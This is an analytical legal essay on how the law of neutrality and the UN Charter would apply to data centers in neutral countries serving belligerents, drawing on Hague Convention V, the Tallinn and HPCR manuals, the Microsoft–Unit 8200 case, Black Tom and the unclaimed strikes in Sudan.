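Article 3 comes closest to a rule about computing. A belligerent may not build "a wireless telegraphy station or other apparatus" on neutral soil to communicate with its forces. It also may not use a station it built there before the war if the station is purely military and was never open for public messages. The delegates had a recent example from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when Russia reached its besieged garrison at Port Arthur through a wireless station at Chefoo, in neutral China.

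Under Article 5, a neutral must not let a belligerent run a military station on its territory. A host that does so is itself breaking the law, and the other belligerent can complain to it.

Articles 7 and 8 limit that duty. A neutral government need not stop exports of arms, munitions or "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet" to either side. It also need not stop a belligerent from using telegraph cables, telephone lines or wireless equipment owned by the neutral state, companies or private people. In 1916, when the United States was neutral, President Woodrow Wilson let the German embassy send coded messages over an American transatlantic cable. The British were spying on the cable and in 1917 deciphered the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered to support Mexico if it tried to take back territory from the United States.

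If the neutral restricts such trade or services, Article 9 requires it to treat both sides alike and to make sure that private owners of cables and wireless equipment do the same. It doesn't have to sell equal amounts to each side.

Under Article 10, a belligerent cannot treat a neutral's resistance to violations of its neutrality as a hostile act, even if the neutral uses force. Switzerland shot down both Allied and Axis aircraft during the Second World War and remained neutral.

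A separate 1907 convention, on naval war, forbids neutral governments to supply belligerents with war material. So a private company in a neutral country may sell shells to an army, but its government may not. The government also may not let a private shipyard fit out a warship for one side. Britain failed to stop the Confederate raider Alabama from leaving a shipyard near Liverpool, and in 1872 an arbitration tribunal ordered it to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the Alabama and other Confederate raiders.

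### Goods, a message service or a military station

A data center could fall under any of three articles of Hague Convention V. The host may leave it alone if it counts as a private sale (Article 7) or a public communications service (Article 8), but must stop it if it counts as a belligerent's military station (Article 3).

If a company in the host country sells processors to the rival's army, Article 7 leaves the host free to allow it. Renting out the same processors in a data center in Johor is harder to classify, because only the results leave the country. Still, it is a private sale of something useful to an army. Article 18 supports treating it that way, since it provides that a neutral person who supplies a belligerent from neutral territory does not thereby take that belligerent's side.

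This reading depends on the seller being private. At Stargate UAE, the chips probably belong to G42, which the Emirati national security adviser controls, so the other belligerent could fairly argue that the government was the supplier. The jurist Julius Stone complained in 1954 that state trading had undermined the old distinction between governments and merchants. Governments also license many exports now. Germany's military manual treats permission for private arms exports as a breach of neutrality where the state controls such exports. The Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare, published in 2009 by Harvard's HPCR program, disagrees, citing a lack of evidence that states run export controls because neutrality requires it.

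Article 8 covers the internet fairly well. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual accepts that a belligerent may route information through neutral networks that are open to the public, and France takes a similar view even of a cyberattack, provided that it has no effect in the neutral state. But a data center also processes information. Article 8 covered a telegraph office that forwarded an army's orders. If its clerks had also worked out where to aim the guns, the other side would have had good reason to consider the office part of the army.

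Article 3 would describe that office better, though its wording is narrow. It covers stations that the belligerent itself established and equipment for communicating with forces, so a commercial cloud that sells to the public falls outside it. A closed data hall that the rival's armed forces built for their own use comes close to it, at least if the hall exchanges data with units in the field.

Rule 171(b) of the HPCR manual goes further than the 1907 text by forbidding belligerents to use neutral territory as a base of operations "for attack, targeting, or intelligence purposes". This describes a belligerent's military use of compute in a neutral country almost exactly. But the manual does not bind any state. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* also doubts that most lawyers would apply the rule to intelligence work on neutral networks.

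The site's status under the law of neutrality depends largely on how the rival's army uses the machines. If the army uses them for payroll or email, the site is probably providing an ordinary service. If it uses them for live targeting, the site is a base of operations. Storing intercepted communications falls somewhere in between, and one data center may be doing all of these things at once.

A host country can breach the duty to be even-handed even if it has done nothing else wrong. If Malaysia barred the rival's armed forces from its data centers during a war but kept serving the attacker's, it would be breaking Article 9, if that article covers cloud services. During Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, Tulip Systems, a hosting company in the United States, offered to host Georgian government websites. If Article 9 applied, Washington may have had to make sure that Russia could buy the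 same service. Nobody has settled whether it did, and it is hard to imagine an American government enforcing such a duty.

### The Tallinn rules

The fullest attempt to update these rules is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), in which legal experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia restated international law for cyber operations. Rules 150 to 154 give the experts' opinion on neutrality. *Non-Participation in Armed Conflict* describes the manual as a "soft law" text that the few military manuals covering cyber warfare do not generally follow.

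The manual treats any public or private cyber infrastructure on neutral territory as neutral, including civilian infrastructure that belongs to a belligerent or its citizens. If the United States and China were at war and Malaysia stayed neutral, server halls in Johor owned by American or Chinese companies would therefore be neutral infrastructure.

Rule 150 of the Tallinn Manual protects neutral cyber infrastructure from belligerents' cyber operations. Rule 151 bars belligerents from using it to exercise "belligerent rights", which include capture and interception as well as attacks. The Oslo Manual, a similar work from 2020, bans only attacks, on the ground that a wider ban would be impossible to apply to networks that cross so many borders. A belligerent that used neutral infrastructure to analyze intercepted calls might therefore break the Tallinn rule but not the Oslo one.

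Rule 152 restates the neutral state's own duty not to knowingly let belligerents use infrastructure on its territory in this way. The host knows of the activity if its own officials detect it or the injured belligerent gives it credible information. The manual's commentary also treats what a state should reasonably have known as knowledge, although governments disagree about this. New Zealand, for example, thinks a state should answer only for what it actually knew.

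Most of the Tallinn experts thought a neutral has no duty to monitor networks constantly and only has to end a violation once it learns of one. Under the HPCR manual, a neutral should watch its territory as far as its means allow. Among governments, the Netherlands sets the strictest standard, considering "constant vigilance" and a permanent scanning capability necessary. France accepts a duty to prevent belligerents from using any digital infrastructure on its soil, apart from ordinary communications. Switzerland mentions only closed systems under its military's control, which would exclude every commercial data center in the country.

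### Phone calls on Dutch servers

The Dutch position was tested in practice when Israeli military intelligence reportedly kept an archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands until 2025. In late 2021, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the commander of the agency, Unit 8200, and supported a plan to give it a customized, segregated area in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that the unit used this area to store recordings of millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. According to the same investigation, the Israeli military used the data to select bombing targets in Gaza (Capital Brief, *Microsoft disables Israel defence ministry services after finding evidence of Gaza surveillance*).

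On 25 September 2025, seven weeks after the report, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, company president Smith (2025) confirmed that the defense ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft acted under its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

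The law of neutrality probably did not govern this archive, because Hamas, Israel's opponent in Gaza, is not a state. If the unit had used it to choose targets in a war against another state, Article 3 would have fit only partly. The segregated area served only the military and was closed to the public, like the stations in that article, but Microsoft had built it, and an archive does not communicate with troops. Under the HPCR manual it would have counted as a base for targeting and intelligence, and the Dutch would have had to end the arrangement once they knew of it. Under the Oslo Manual they probably would not have had to, since nobody was launching attacks from the servers themselves.

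The Dutch government might not have known what the customer was storing. Microsoft says it never opened the customer's files and reviewed only its own records, such as accounts and internal emails. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that the company could not get. If Microsoft needed a newspaper's reporting to learn what a customer was storing, the Dutch government was unlikely to find out by itself. A belligerent that wanted the Dutch to act would have had to bring them the evidence.

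The unit moved the data off Microsoft's servers within days of the report and planned to switch to Amazon's cloud, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties later filed a complaint alleging that the records went from servers in the European Union to Israel, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. This is a good outcome for the law of neutrality because a belligerent has stopped using neutral soil, but it changes very little for the opposing belligerent because the archive still exists.

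### The self-help rule

When a neutral does not stop a violation of its neutrality, older law lets the injured belligerent stop it. Britain's boarding of the Altmark in Norwegian waters in 1940 is a famous example. Kudrin quotes the modern rule from the HPCR manual: if a belligerent's use of neutral territory is a serious violation, its opponent may use the force needed to end it "in the absence of any feasible and timely alternative".

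The US Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations also allows action against enemy forces in neutral waters when the neutral "cannot or will not" keep them out. In 1999 the Pentagon's lawyers claimed a wider right to use force against a continuing threat on neutral territory if the neutral was unable or unwilling to stop attacks from there.

The San Remo Manual of 1994, on naval war, also requires the belligerent to notify the neutral state and give it a reasonable time to end the violation. The belligerent may use force only if the violation seriously and immediately threatens its security, and then only as much as is strictly necessary. Under the HPCR manual, the belligerent may skip the notice when the threat is immediate and nothing else would work in time.

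The violation must be serious, which the Tallinn experts judged by the war as a whole. Their example of one that would not qualify is a belligerent preparing, from neutral soil, to hack the personal email of low-ranking enemy soldiers. A system that assigns drones to targets every few minutes would easily qualify, while a backup copy of old surveillance footage is a doubtful case. The violation must also give the belligerent committing it some military advantage. Otherwise only the neutral state may respond.

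If the conditions are met, the neutral state must tolerate the strike. The UN Charter allows a country to defend itself against an armed attack, but under classical neutrality law, if the UAE had let the rival run its targeting from Abu Dhabi, it could not lawfully shoot down the missile.

Like the "unwilling or unable" argument, the rule permits only the force needed to end the violation. If the rival has already moved the work elsewhere, bombing the site would not end the violation, so the right to act has lapsed.

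### Has the Charter replaced it?

Governments wrote the rules of neutrality when international law still allowed states to go to war. The UN Charter now forbids the use of force, and under Article 103 a member's Charter obligations prevail over its other treaties. Britain's military manual concludes that the Charter has "to a large extent" superseded the traditional law of neutrality. It accepts that a belligerent may sometimes act against enemy forces on neutral soil, but it treats such action as self-defense, subject to the ordinary rules on self-defense.

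In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the principle of neutrality applies to every international armed conflict, subject to the relevant provisions of the UN Charter. This confirms that the law of neutrality still applies and that the Charter takes precedence over it, but the Court did not explain what happens to the self-help rule.

Marco Roscini, a scholar of cyber warfare law, would allow force on neutral soil only if the aggressor in the war is using that territory for hostilities against its victim, and if force is necessary and proportionate to repel the attack. The Security Council could also authorize it. The Oslo Manual likewise allows such force only in self-defense or with the Council's permission. *Neutrality* describes self-help as an exception that still applies, and says that any other unjustified force against a neutral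 breaches Article 2(4).

The two views differ most when the state claiming self-help started the war. Neutrality law gives both sides the same rights, so on the older view an aggressor could bomb a data center in a neutral country if its victim was using it to fight back. On the Charter view it could not, because an aggressor has no right of self-defense. The views also differ over violations that are not part of an attack. Hosting a rival's intelligence archive might breach neutrality badly enough to justify self-help on the older view, but destroying the archive might do nothing to repel an armed attack, as the Charter view requires.

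The Charter view is stronger. Article 103 supports it, and Britain had little success pleading self-help in the Corfu Channel case. It would also be odd if a neutral country had less protection from force than a country far from any war. But the self-help rule may still help to define necessity. A victim of aggression that has warned the host, waited a reasonable time and found no other way to stop the attack has much of what it needs to show that force was necessary.

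### States that take sides without fighting

The Hague rules divide states into belligerents and impartial neutrals, but many governments help one side without fighting. Italy called itself "non-belligerent" from September 1939 to June 1940, while it backed Germany without entering the war. The United States never adopted the label, but before Pearl Harbor it also backed Britain, supplying destroyers and eventually escorting Allied shipping in the Atlantic.

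Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived the old argument over whether the law recognizes a status between neutrality and being a party to a war. Western governments sent Ukraine weapons, often from their own armies' stocks, which a strictly neutral government may not do. Redaelli and Bultrini think this practice supports the existence of such a status. They point out that France, Germany and Italy have armed Ukraine for years without becoming parties to the war, and they also find the status in the drafting history of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

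In *Gulf Limbo*, an essay on the Gulf states in the Iran war, Lottaz replies that non-belligerency is a political posture that no treaty recognizes, apart from two passing references in the law of armed conflict. States that adopt it give up impartiality but hope to keep a neutral's protection. In his view, they lose the most important part of that protection, the inviolability of their territory. He even suggests that the Gulf states became parties to the war by hosting American bases, as Panama did in the Second World War when it leased land to the United States. The comparison is weak, because Panama had also declared war on the Axis.

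Other lawyers defend aid to Ukraine through "qualified neutrality", which lets a state favor the victim of aggression. A narrow version requires a binding Security Council decision naming the aggressor, since both sides in most wars claim self-defense. Russia can veto any such decision against it. In March 2022 the General Assembly deplored Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5, but its resolution was not binding.

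Even if Lottaz is right that a non-belligerent forfeits inviolability under the 1907 rules, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter still protects it, as it does every state, impartial or not. An attacker would still need a right of self-defense that extended to the host.

A state that hosts compute may go from neutral to non-belligerent without much thought. In 2022, for example, Ukraine moved much of its government data to commercial clouds in other European countries. If a host state merely allows a private company to sell that service, it can rely on Articles 7 and 8 of Hague Convention V. If its government pays for the servers or runs them, it is no longer strictly neutral, just as if it had donated artillery shells.

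Alliances make impartiality even harder. Germany declared itself neutral in the Iraq war of 2003 but let American forces keep using their bases there. *Neutrality* considers that a violation, though it accepts that the law for alliance members is unsettled. Norway would have the same difficulty if the United States went to war and its armed forces used a data center there.

The host government's knowledge also matters. In Dawn's *Legal vs political neutrality* (2026), a former Pakistani law minister argued that Gulf governments may not have had advance or detailed knowledge of how the bases were being used against Iran. He thought Iran should respect their "political neutrality", meaning their open opposition to the war, even if the bases compromised their legal neutrality. This is more advice to Tehran than an account of the law, but a host that rents out server halls could more convincingly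 claim not to know how they were being used.

### Black Tom

The best-known attack on war supplies in a neutral country happened in New York Harbor on 30 July 1916, when German agents set fires at Black Tom, a depot in Jersey City. About a thousand tons of munitions awaiting shipment to Germany's enemies, mainly Russia, blew up. The explosion killed several people, broke windows in Manhattan and caused some $20 million of damage.

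The United States was neutral in 1915, and American companies were selling munitions to the Allies, as Article 7 allowed. Germany could have bought munitions too, but the British navy controlled the Atlantic, so in practice only the Allies could collect them. Germany complained that this was not real neutrality. The US government replied that changing its rules during the war to one side's disadvantage would itself be unneutral.

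The shells were clearly a military objective, but Germany still violated American neutrality by destroying them. The self-help rule did not excuse the attack, because the United States had broken no duty that Germany could enforce.

In 1930 a joint German-American commission dismissed the compensation claims for Black Tom and for a 1917 fire at a shell factory in nearby Kingsland, because the evidence did not connect Germany to the fires. The Americans had the case reopened by showing that German witnesses had lied. In June 1939, after the German commissioner had walked out, the commission found Germany responsible, and that October it awarded about $50 million. Hitler's government did not pay. West Germany agreed to a settlement in 1953 and made the last payment in 1979.

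The Black Tom award is a weaker precedent than it looks. In the peace treaty of 1921, Germany had accepted liability for damage its agents did to Americans during the war, including the years when the United States was neutral. The commission therefore had to decide who started the fires, but did not need to rule on Article 1. The case is better evidence of how hard it can be to prove sabotage. Officials at first suspected carelessness, and it took 23 years to prove that German agents were responsible. Sabotage of a data center's cooling system could be just as hard to trace.

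Compute also differs from shells in that it can be used in the war without leaving the neutral country, which strengthens an attacker's case for striking it there. The munitions at Black Tom could not hurt a German soldier until a ship had carried them across the Atlantic, and Germany was entitled to attack an enemy ship carrying them on the high seas. A targeting system can help kill people at the front while the computers running it stay in Johor, so there is no ship to intercept.

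### The two wartime cases

In the civilian wartime case, the host may let private companies sell computing to the rival's banks and shops, just as it may let them sell wheat. The data center is neutral infrastructure even if the rival's citizens own it. The host has broken no rule, so the attacker cannot justify a strike as self-help. A strike would breach Article 1 as well as the Charter, and the servers would also have to qualify as military objectives. If the host had banned the attacker's companies while serving the rival's, the attacker could object under Article 9 and restrict its own trade in return, but could not use force.

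The attacker would owe the host compensation for a strike, even one made by mistake. When American bombers hit the Swiss town of Schaffhausen in 1944, the United States apologized and paid damages.

When the rival's military uses the site in wartime, the attacker can seriously argue that the host has a duty to act. Live targeting for the rival's army is more than a message service, and the HPCR manual would treat the site as a base of operations. The attacker should tell the host which customer is doing what, and in which hall. The host must then stop it, under rules that apply to both sides' armed forces. It may use its police, and under Article 10 the rival cannot treat that as hostile.

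If the host does nothing, the older law would allow either belligerent to strike the data hall after a reasonable time. The UN Charter should prevail over that law. Under the Charter, only a state defending itself against the rival's aggression could strike, and only if the work in that hall was part of the attack. That state would also have to use the least destructive method that worked. If the rival moved its software to another country the day after the warning arrived, its opponent would have no right to strike the original hall, even though the targeting continued from the new location.

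## The strikes in Sudan in 2009 and 2012

The nearest modern precedents for striking a rival's supplies in a third country without admitting it come from Sudan. In early 2009 aircraft attacked smugglers in the desert near the Red Sea, and in October 2012 aircraft bombed an arms factory in Khartoum. Sudan blamed Israel, which neither confirmed nor denied carrying out the attacks. The reported aim was to stop Iranian weapons from reaching Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza. In the terms this report uses for data centers, Israel was the alleged attacker, Sudan was the host, and Hamas, backed by Iran, was the rival.

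### Convoys in the desert

On 18 January 2009 Israel ended a 22-day assault on Gaza without having cut off Hamas's supply of weapons. Israeli officials said that some weapons went by sea from Iran to Yemen and others came from Sudan's own arms market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel suspected in Sudan airstrikes*. Weapons from both sources then went overland through Sudan and Egypt. In mid-January, two warplanes hit a convoy northwest of Port Sudan. A Sudanese official described a second attack three weeks later, and a third in which many of the smuggled weapons exploded. Africa Confidential's *Air strikes and silence* (2009) also counted three raids, but placed one at sea.

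For two months Sudan's government did not mention the attacks. In the last week of March an Egyptian newspaper reported that American planes had destroyed a convoy. American officials then told CBS that the planes were Israeli, according to Sudan Tribune's *Israeli warplanes conducted air strike on arms smugglers in Sudan* (2009).

There is no reliable count of the dead. CBS reported that 39 people died in a convoy of 17 trucks. A spokesman for Sudan's transport ministry said 14 people died in that convoy, but thought the three attacks together had killed as many as 800. A government spokesman told The New York Times that more than 100 had died. In May the defense minister told parliament that 119 people had died, 56 of them smugglers and 63 of them migrants from Ethiopia, Somalia and elsewhere, according to Ynetnews' *State media*. The transport ministry spokesman said that many of the dead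 were boys of 12 or 13 who had hoped to earn money.

If the trucks carried rockets for Hamas while Israel was fighting it, they were probably military objectives. The migrants were still civilians. Whoever ordered the attack had to weigh their lives against the value of destroying the cargo, but a government that does not admit to an attack does not have to explain what it knew about the passengers.

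Sudanese officials also disagreed about the cargo. The transport minister told the news agency AFP that the trucks held illegal weapons, as Abu Edries (2009) reported in *Sudan confirms Israeli air raid*. The foreign ministry's spokesman thought they were carrying smuggled goods but no weapons, and a senior Hamas official denied that any arms were going to Gaza. American officials said that an operative of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had gone to Sudan to organize the smuggling, according to Al Arabiya's *Sudan says suspects Israel was behind attacks*.

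The closest thing to an Israeli admission came from Ehud Olmert, the outgoing prime minister. Without mentioning Sudan, he told a conference in Herzliya on 26 March that Israel struck terrorist infrastructure wherever it could, near or far, in ways that increased deterrence. The Forward quoted him as saying that there was no point in going into detail, that everybody could use their imagination, and that "there is no place where Israel cannot operate". According to Israel National News, unnamed Israeli officials told Time magazine that an informant's tip had left Israel less than a week to plan, and that F-16 fighters had made two runs at the convoy while F-15s stood guard.

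Sudan's protest was slow and weak. Its foreign ministry said it had first suspected the Americans, who denied involvement, and that the attacker was "most probably" Israel. It would not react until it had finished investigating. In May the investigation was still open, and the defense minister did not tell parliament who was responsible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Sudan Air strike earlier this year killed 119*. This was strange for a government that regularly denounced Israel, and Africa Confidential heard that Khartoum had known all along whose planes they were. The most likely reason is embarrassment, since a formal complaint would have drawn attention to Sudan's air defenses and to what the trucks were carrying.

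### The case Israel did not make

Israel might have had a serious argument that Sudan was unwilling or unable to stop the arms shipments. On 22 January 2009, between the first two reported raids, the US State Department told its embassy in Khartoum to follow up an earlier request that Sudan stop cargo flights believed to be bringing weapons from Iran. The embassy was also to remind Sudan that Security Council Resolution 1747 barred Iran from exporting arms. Sudan Tribune's *Clinton asks Sudan to block Iranian arms supplies to Hamas* (2010) reprints the cable, which WikiLeaks had obtained.

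Sudan's foreign minister, Deng Alor, told the Americans that he strongly supported stopping the flights. But Sudan Tribune's *Wikileaks* (2010) explained that he belonged to a former southern rebel movement that shared power with the ruling party, and the ruling party denied that any arms crossed the country. Under Deeks's procedure, Israel could have pointed to the warnings, a minister who wanted to act but probably lacked the power, and a second convoy a few weeks later.

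That argument has gaps. The requests came from Washington, they concerned planes rather than trucks, and Resolution 1747 did not authorize anyone to use force. Israel would also have had to show that Hamas's rocket fire was an armed attack that justified self-defense in a third country. Other governments never had to take a position on the argument because Israel did not present it to them.

### Yarmouk

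At about half past midnight on 24 October 2012, explosions shook Yarmouk, a military complex in southern Khartoum with an ammunition factory, close to homes and a fuel depot, and two people died. Twenty minutes later, the governor of Khartoum said that nobody yet knew the cause. By the end of the day, the information minister, Ahmed Belal Osman, had blamed Israel. According to Dixon's *Sudan accuses Israel of bombing arms factory*, he said that four planes had bombed the complex using technology that evaded Sudan's air defenses, and that rocket debris proved the planes were Israeli.

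One resident told a journalist that he had seen two planes, and another reported three. Contacts of the Satellite Sentinel Project, an American group that usually tracked the Sudanese army's attacks on civilians, described three fast jets and a larger plane flying much higher.

The best independent evidence comes from satellite images in the Satellite Sentinel Project's *Explosions in Khartoum* (2012). On 12 October, a shed 60 meters long stood on the site, with about 40 shipping containers stacked beside it. By 25 October, the shed and containers were gone. At least six craters, each about 16 meters wide, lay near the center of the blast, and the analysts judged them consistent with bombs or missiles from aircraft. At least 21 other buildings were heavily damaged, all within 700 meters of the center.

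An accident in a munitions store could flatten a shed, but it would be unlikely to leave six similar craters. The images therefore support Sudan's claim that somebody bombed the factory, but they do not show whose aircraft did it. The analysts could not confirm that the containers were still there on the night of the explosions, though the scale of the destruction suggested a volatile cargo.

Several people claimed an Iranian connection. According to Lee's *Bombing of Khartoum Arms Facility Was Raised in UNSC But Went Nowhere*, the allegation at the UN was that Yarmouk had helped pass Iranian weapons to Hamas. The Enough Project, an American campaign group, quoted a retired Israeli official who said that any actions in Sudan would be meant to counter "a real, immediate threat". Press reports also noted that Iranian naval vessels had docked at Port Sudan.

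Sudan's foreign ministry denied any Iranian link to the factory, and the information minister said that Israel wanted to cripple Sudan's own arms industry. No public evidence shows that Iran owned any of the factory. Bellingcat's *Inside the Machiavellian Sudanese Foreign Policy* (2014) reports that Sudan's foreign minister, Ali Karti, later said that Iran had offered to build air defenses on the Red Sea coast after the raid and that Sudan had refused. Karti was visiting Saudi Arabia, Iran's regional competitor, so he had reason to stress the refusal, but such an offer suggests fairly close military ties.

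Israel again refused to comment. Its defense minister, Ehud Barak, told Israeli television, "There is nothing I can say about this ..." according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Sudan's government reserved the right to respond at a time and place of its choosing, but there is no sign that it ever did.

### The complaint in New York

This time Sudan went to the Security Council at once. On 24 October its ambassador, Daffa-Alla Elhag Ali Osman, told the Council that four Israeli aircraft had entered Sudanese airspace and attacked the factory, and asked for a condemnation. When a journalist asked about the explosion the same day, the UN Secretary-General's spokesman said that the UN had seen the media reports and had nothing to add.

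The ambassador put the complaint in writing in *Letter dated 25 October 2012 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (Osman, 2012), which the UN circulated as S/2012/790. He blamed the Israeli Air Force, reported two civilians dead and a third person seriously injured, and described the factory as a maker of "traditional weapons and ammunition". He called the raid a violation of the Charter and of Sudan's sovereignty, promised to send the findings of a national investigation, and expected the Council to take "appropriate measures".

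The letter has four short paragraphs. Osman included no evidence and did not even give the number of aircraft. He also did not invoke Article 51 or repeat his government's threat to respond. Some Sudanese diplomats told Lee, who ran the news site Inner City Press, that a second, more detailed letter would follow.

On 7 November Lee asked the Council's president for that month, Hardeep Singh Puri of India, what had happened to the complaint. Puri said that one member had raised it and that the Council had asked the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, for more information. He said the staff had none, "and that is where it is".

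Sudan then turned to the Arab League, whose council adopted resolution 7574 on the raid at an extraordinary session in Cairo on 12 November. Sudan chaired the Arab Group at the UN, and the Sudanese ambassador forwarded the resolution to the Security Council five days later. The UN circulated it on 28 November as S/2012/864. The catalogue entry, United Nations' *Letter dated 17 November 2012 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (2012), refers to "alleged" Israeli military activities. The Security Council adopted no resolution on the raid and issued no statement.

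### Why nothing followed

Few governments wanted to defend Sudan. The International Criminal Court had indicted its president, Omar al-Bashir, for genocide and war crimes in Darfur. The United States listed the country as a state sponsor of terrorism and kept it under broad trade sanctions. The Security Council had imposed an arms embargo over Darfur, and in May 2012 it threatened Sudan with further measures over its fighting with South Sudan. Council members that had spent the year pressing Sudan to stop its own bombing were unlikely to lead a campaign on its behalf.

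Israel's silence also made it easier for other governments not to respond. When a government admits to a raid and explains it, as the United States did after firing missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum in 1998, other governments have a statement to answer. After the Yarmouk strike, diplomats could say that the facts were unclear, because the Secretariat had no information of its own and the satellite images, which came from a private group, could not be used to identify the planes.

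Sudan's isolation probably better explains why the Security Council did not condemn the strikes than the fact that no state had admitted to them. Israel did not admit to the 1988 raid that killed Khalil al-Wazir in Tunis either, and the Council still condemned it, though without expressly naming Israel as the culprit. Tunisia was on good terms with the West, and the United States let the resolution pass, but Sudan could not count on similar US restraint in 2012.

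Sudan's government may not have wanted a thorough inquiry, because investigators at the factory would have asked what had been in the containers, and any Iranian arms there would have violated Security Council Resolution 1747. A host state will find it hard to ask the Council for help while hiding something from it.

### What an unclaimed strike adds to the law

Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in *Nicaragua*, customary law on force can change when a state claims a new right or exception and other states accept it. *State silence in international law* (Azaria, 2026), a talk to government lawyers by a professor at University College London, applies that reasoning to new readings of the UN Charter as well. Israel claimed no right in Sudan, so nobody can tell which rule its conduct is supposed to support. It might be a right to destroy arms shipments anywhere, or only during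 a war, or only after the host has ignored a warning.

Lawyers disagree about whether a secret operation counts as state practice once other governments discover it, and Aronsson-Storrier compares the main positions in *Publicity in International Law-Making*. The International Law Commission requires only that other states know about the conduct. A committee of the International Law Association, a scholarly body, concluded in 2000 that a discovered act probably does not count unless the state argues that it was legally justified. The strike on Yarmouk could meet the Commission's requirement, since Sudan told the whole Security Council about it, but it does not meet the committee's, because no state has argued that the strike was legally justified.

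Aronsson-Storrier also examines the usual reasons for excluding covert force. One is that states cannot react to what they do not know, but other states knew of the convoy strikes from March 2009. Another is that a state hides an operation because it believes it is breaking the law. She answers that governments have other motives for secrecy, such as protecting trade or avoiding a diplomatic crisis. Israel may have kept quiet so that Sudan and Egypt would feel less pressure to respond. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that it either thought the strikes were illegal or claimed a legal right to carry them out.

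In *Concluding Remarks* (2020), Aronsson-Storrier proposes counting conduct as practice once it is both publicly known and acknowledged. By that test Yarmouk does not count, and the convoy strikes are harder to classify because of Olmert's speech. In *Quasi-Covert Operations and the Identification of Claims* (2020), she discusses conduct that a government admits or justifies only in part, mainly American drone strikes in Pakistan, and warns that such conduct leaves other states unsure when they need to object.

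Olmert offered little legal argument to dispute. He boasted of Israel's reach and spoke of deterrence, which is a motive but not a legal justification. A lawyer defending the strikes would have preferred that he not mention deterrence, because self-defense allows a state to use force to stop an attack, but not merely to frighten its enemies.

In *Unacknowledged Operations* (2020), Aronsson-Storrier argues that an act nobody admits to can still help to update the vague definition of "force" if it leads to enough expert debate. Such an act would not do the same for a claimed right to strike before a threat is imminent, because states have argued about that right much more actively. So an unclaimed cyberattack that ruined a data center's cooling might affect what lawyers count as force, but an unclaimed missile strike on a training run would do very little to establish a right to stop dangerous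 AI models by force.

### When silence counts as acceptance

Some lawyers treat a lack of protest as a sign that other states accept what happened. Azaria sets out three conditions that must be met before silence can count as acceptance. First, the circumstances must have called for an objection, which in her view requires at least a clear and consistent legal claim that affects the silent state's rights. Second, the silent state must have known about the claim, or be taken to have known, and have been able to react. Third, a reasonable time must have passed.

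The Sudanese cases do not meet the first condition, because there was no legal claim. Azaria would expect the members of the Security Council to give their views on a justification for force. They certainly knew about Yarmouk, but they had no justification to assess. Not everyone was silent either, since Sudan protested in writing and the Arab League adopted a resolution.

Egypt's response is harder to interpret. Its foreign minister said in April 2009 that his government had known about the strikes on the convoys, according to a headline in UNMIS's *Media Monitoring Report* (2009), a press digest from the UN mission in Sudan. Azaria thinks that states in the region may have more reason to speak, and Egypt borders Sudan. But Egypt was also trying to stop Iranian arms from crossing its territory to Gaza. It may have welcomed the result of the strikes without accepting that foreign states have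 a right to bomb any country that smugglers use.

Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum are more cautious still. After studying how lawyers use silence in arguments about force, they conclude in *Quantum of Silence* (2019) that no amount of silence has "clear doctrinal force". They found more than 400 letters, sent by the end of 2018, in which governments reported acts of self-defense to the Security Council. UN members do not routinely receive these letters, so a state that fails to answer one may never have seen it. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum also note in *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019) that scholars who cite silence mostly do so to support wider rights to use force.

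A host should not rely too heavily on this caution. Azaria observes that international courts have rarely accepted excuses for a state's silence, such as good neighborly relations or economic interests. If an attacker publicly claimed a right to destroy foreign compute and the host said nothing for fear of losing trade, a court might later hold that silence against it.

### Whether tolerance wears the rule away

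The contrary view is that legal arguments about claims and acceptance leave out what governments learn from experience. Sudan also accused Israel of a strike near Port Sudan in April 2011, and a similar attack there killed one person in May 2012. The Yarmouk strike followed five months later, in the capital. If a state can do this repeatedly without consequences, the ban on force starts to look optional, even if nobody announces an exception to it.

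Azaria warns that a rule can lapse, or fall into desuetude, when states widely violate it and none object. She sees no evidence that the ban on force is close to lapsing. The ban is also a peremptory norm, so she would want weighty evidence of acceptance across the international community before concluding that states had changed it. A few raids on Sudan, an isolated country, fall far short of such evidence.

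She also worries that if nobody objects to unclaimed strikes, a government that wants to change the law could later describe them as established practice and openly claim the right that Israel never claimed. Aronsson-Storrier makes the related point that scholars and other experts gain influence over the law when states stay out of a debate. In both accounts, the law would change only after somebody had made the claim, so other states would have another chance to reject it.

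The erosion argument is stronger as a political argument. The Council's inaction over Yarmouk might embolden an attacker planning to hit a data center. How well it predicts the likely consequences of such a strike depends on whether the host country resembles Sudan.

### A factory and a data center

The strikes in the desert stayed out of the news for two months because they hit smugglers on a remote road. If a data center went offline, its customers, perhaps in several countries, would notice within minutes, and a listed company that owned the chips would soon have to tell its shareholders about a loss of that size. Missiles and drones also leave debris. An attacker that wanted to keep its role in doubt would do better with sabotage.

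It would be harder to establish what a data center had been used for before a strike. The explosions at Yarmouk were evidence that the containers had held something volatile, but burned servers look the same whether they ran a bank's accounts or an army's targeting software. If the attacker stayed silent, outsiders would have little reason to believe that the target was military.

Yarmouk was a Sudanese military factory, and no other government publicly complained of losing property there. A strike on Stargate UAE would interrupt an American company's service, so Washington would have its own reasons to demand an explanation. A strike on American or Chinese compute would draw more of a response at the Security Council than one member's question to the Secretariat, though a veto could still block any resolution.

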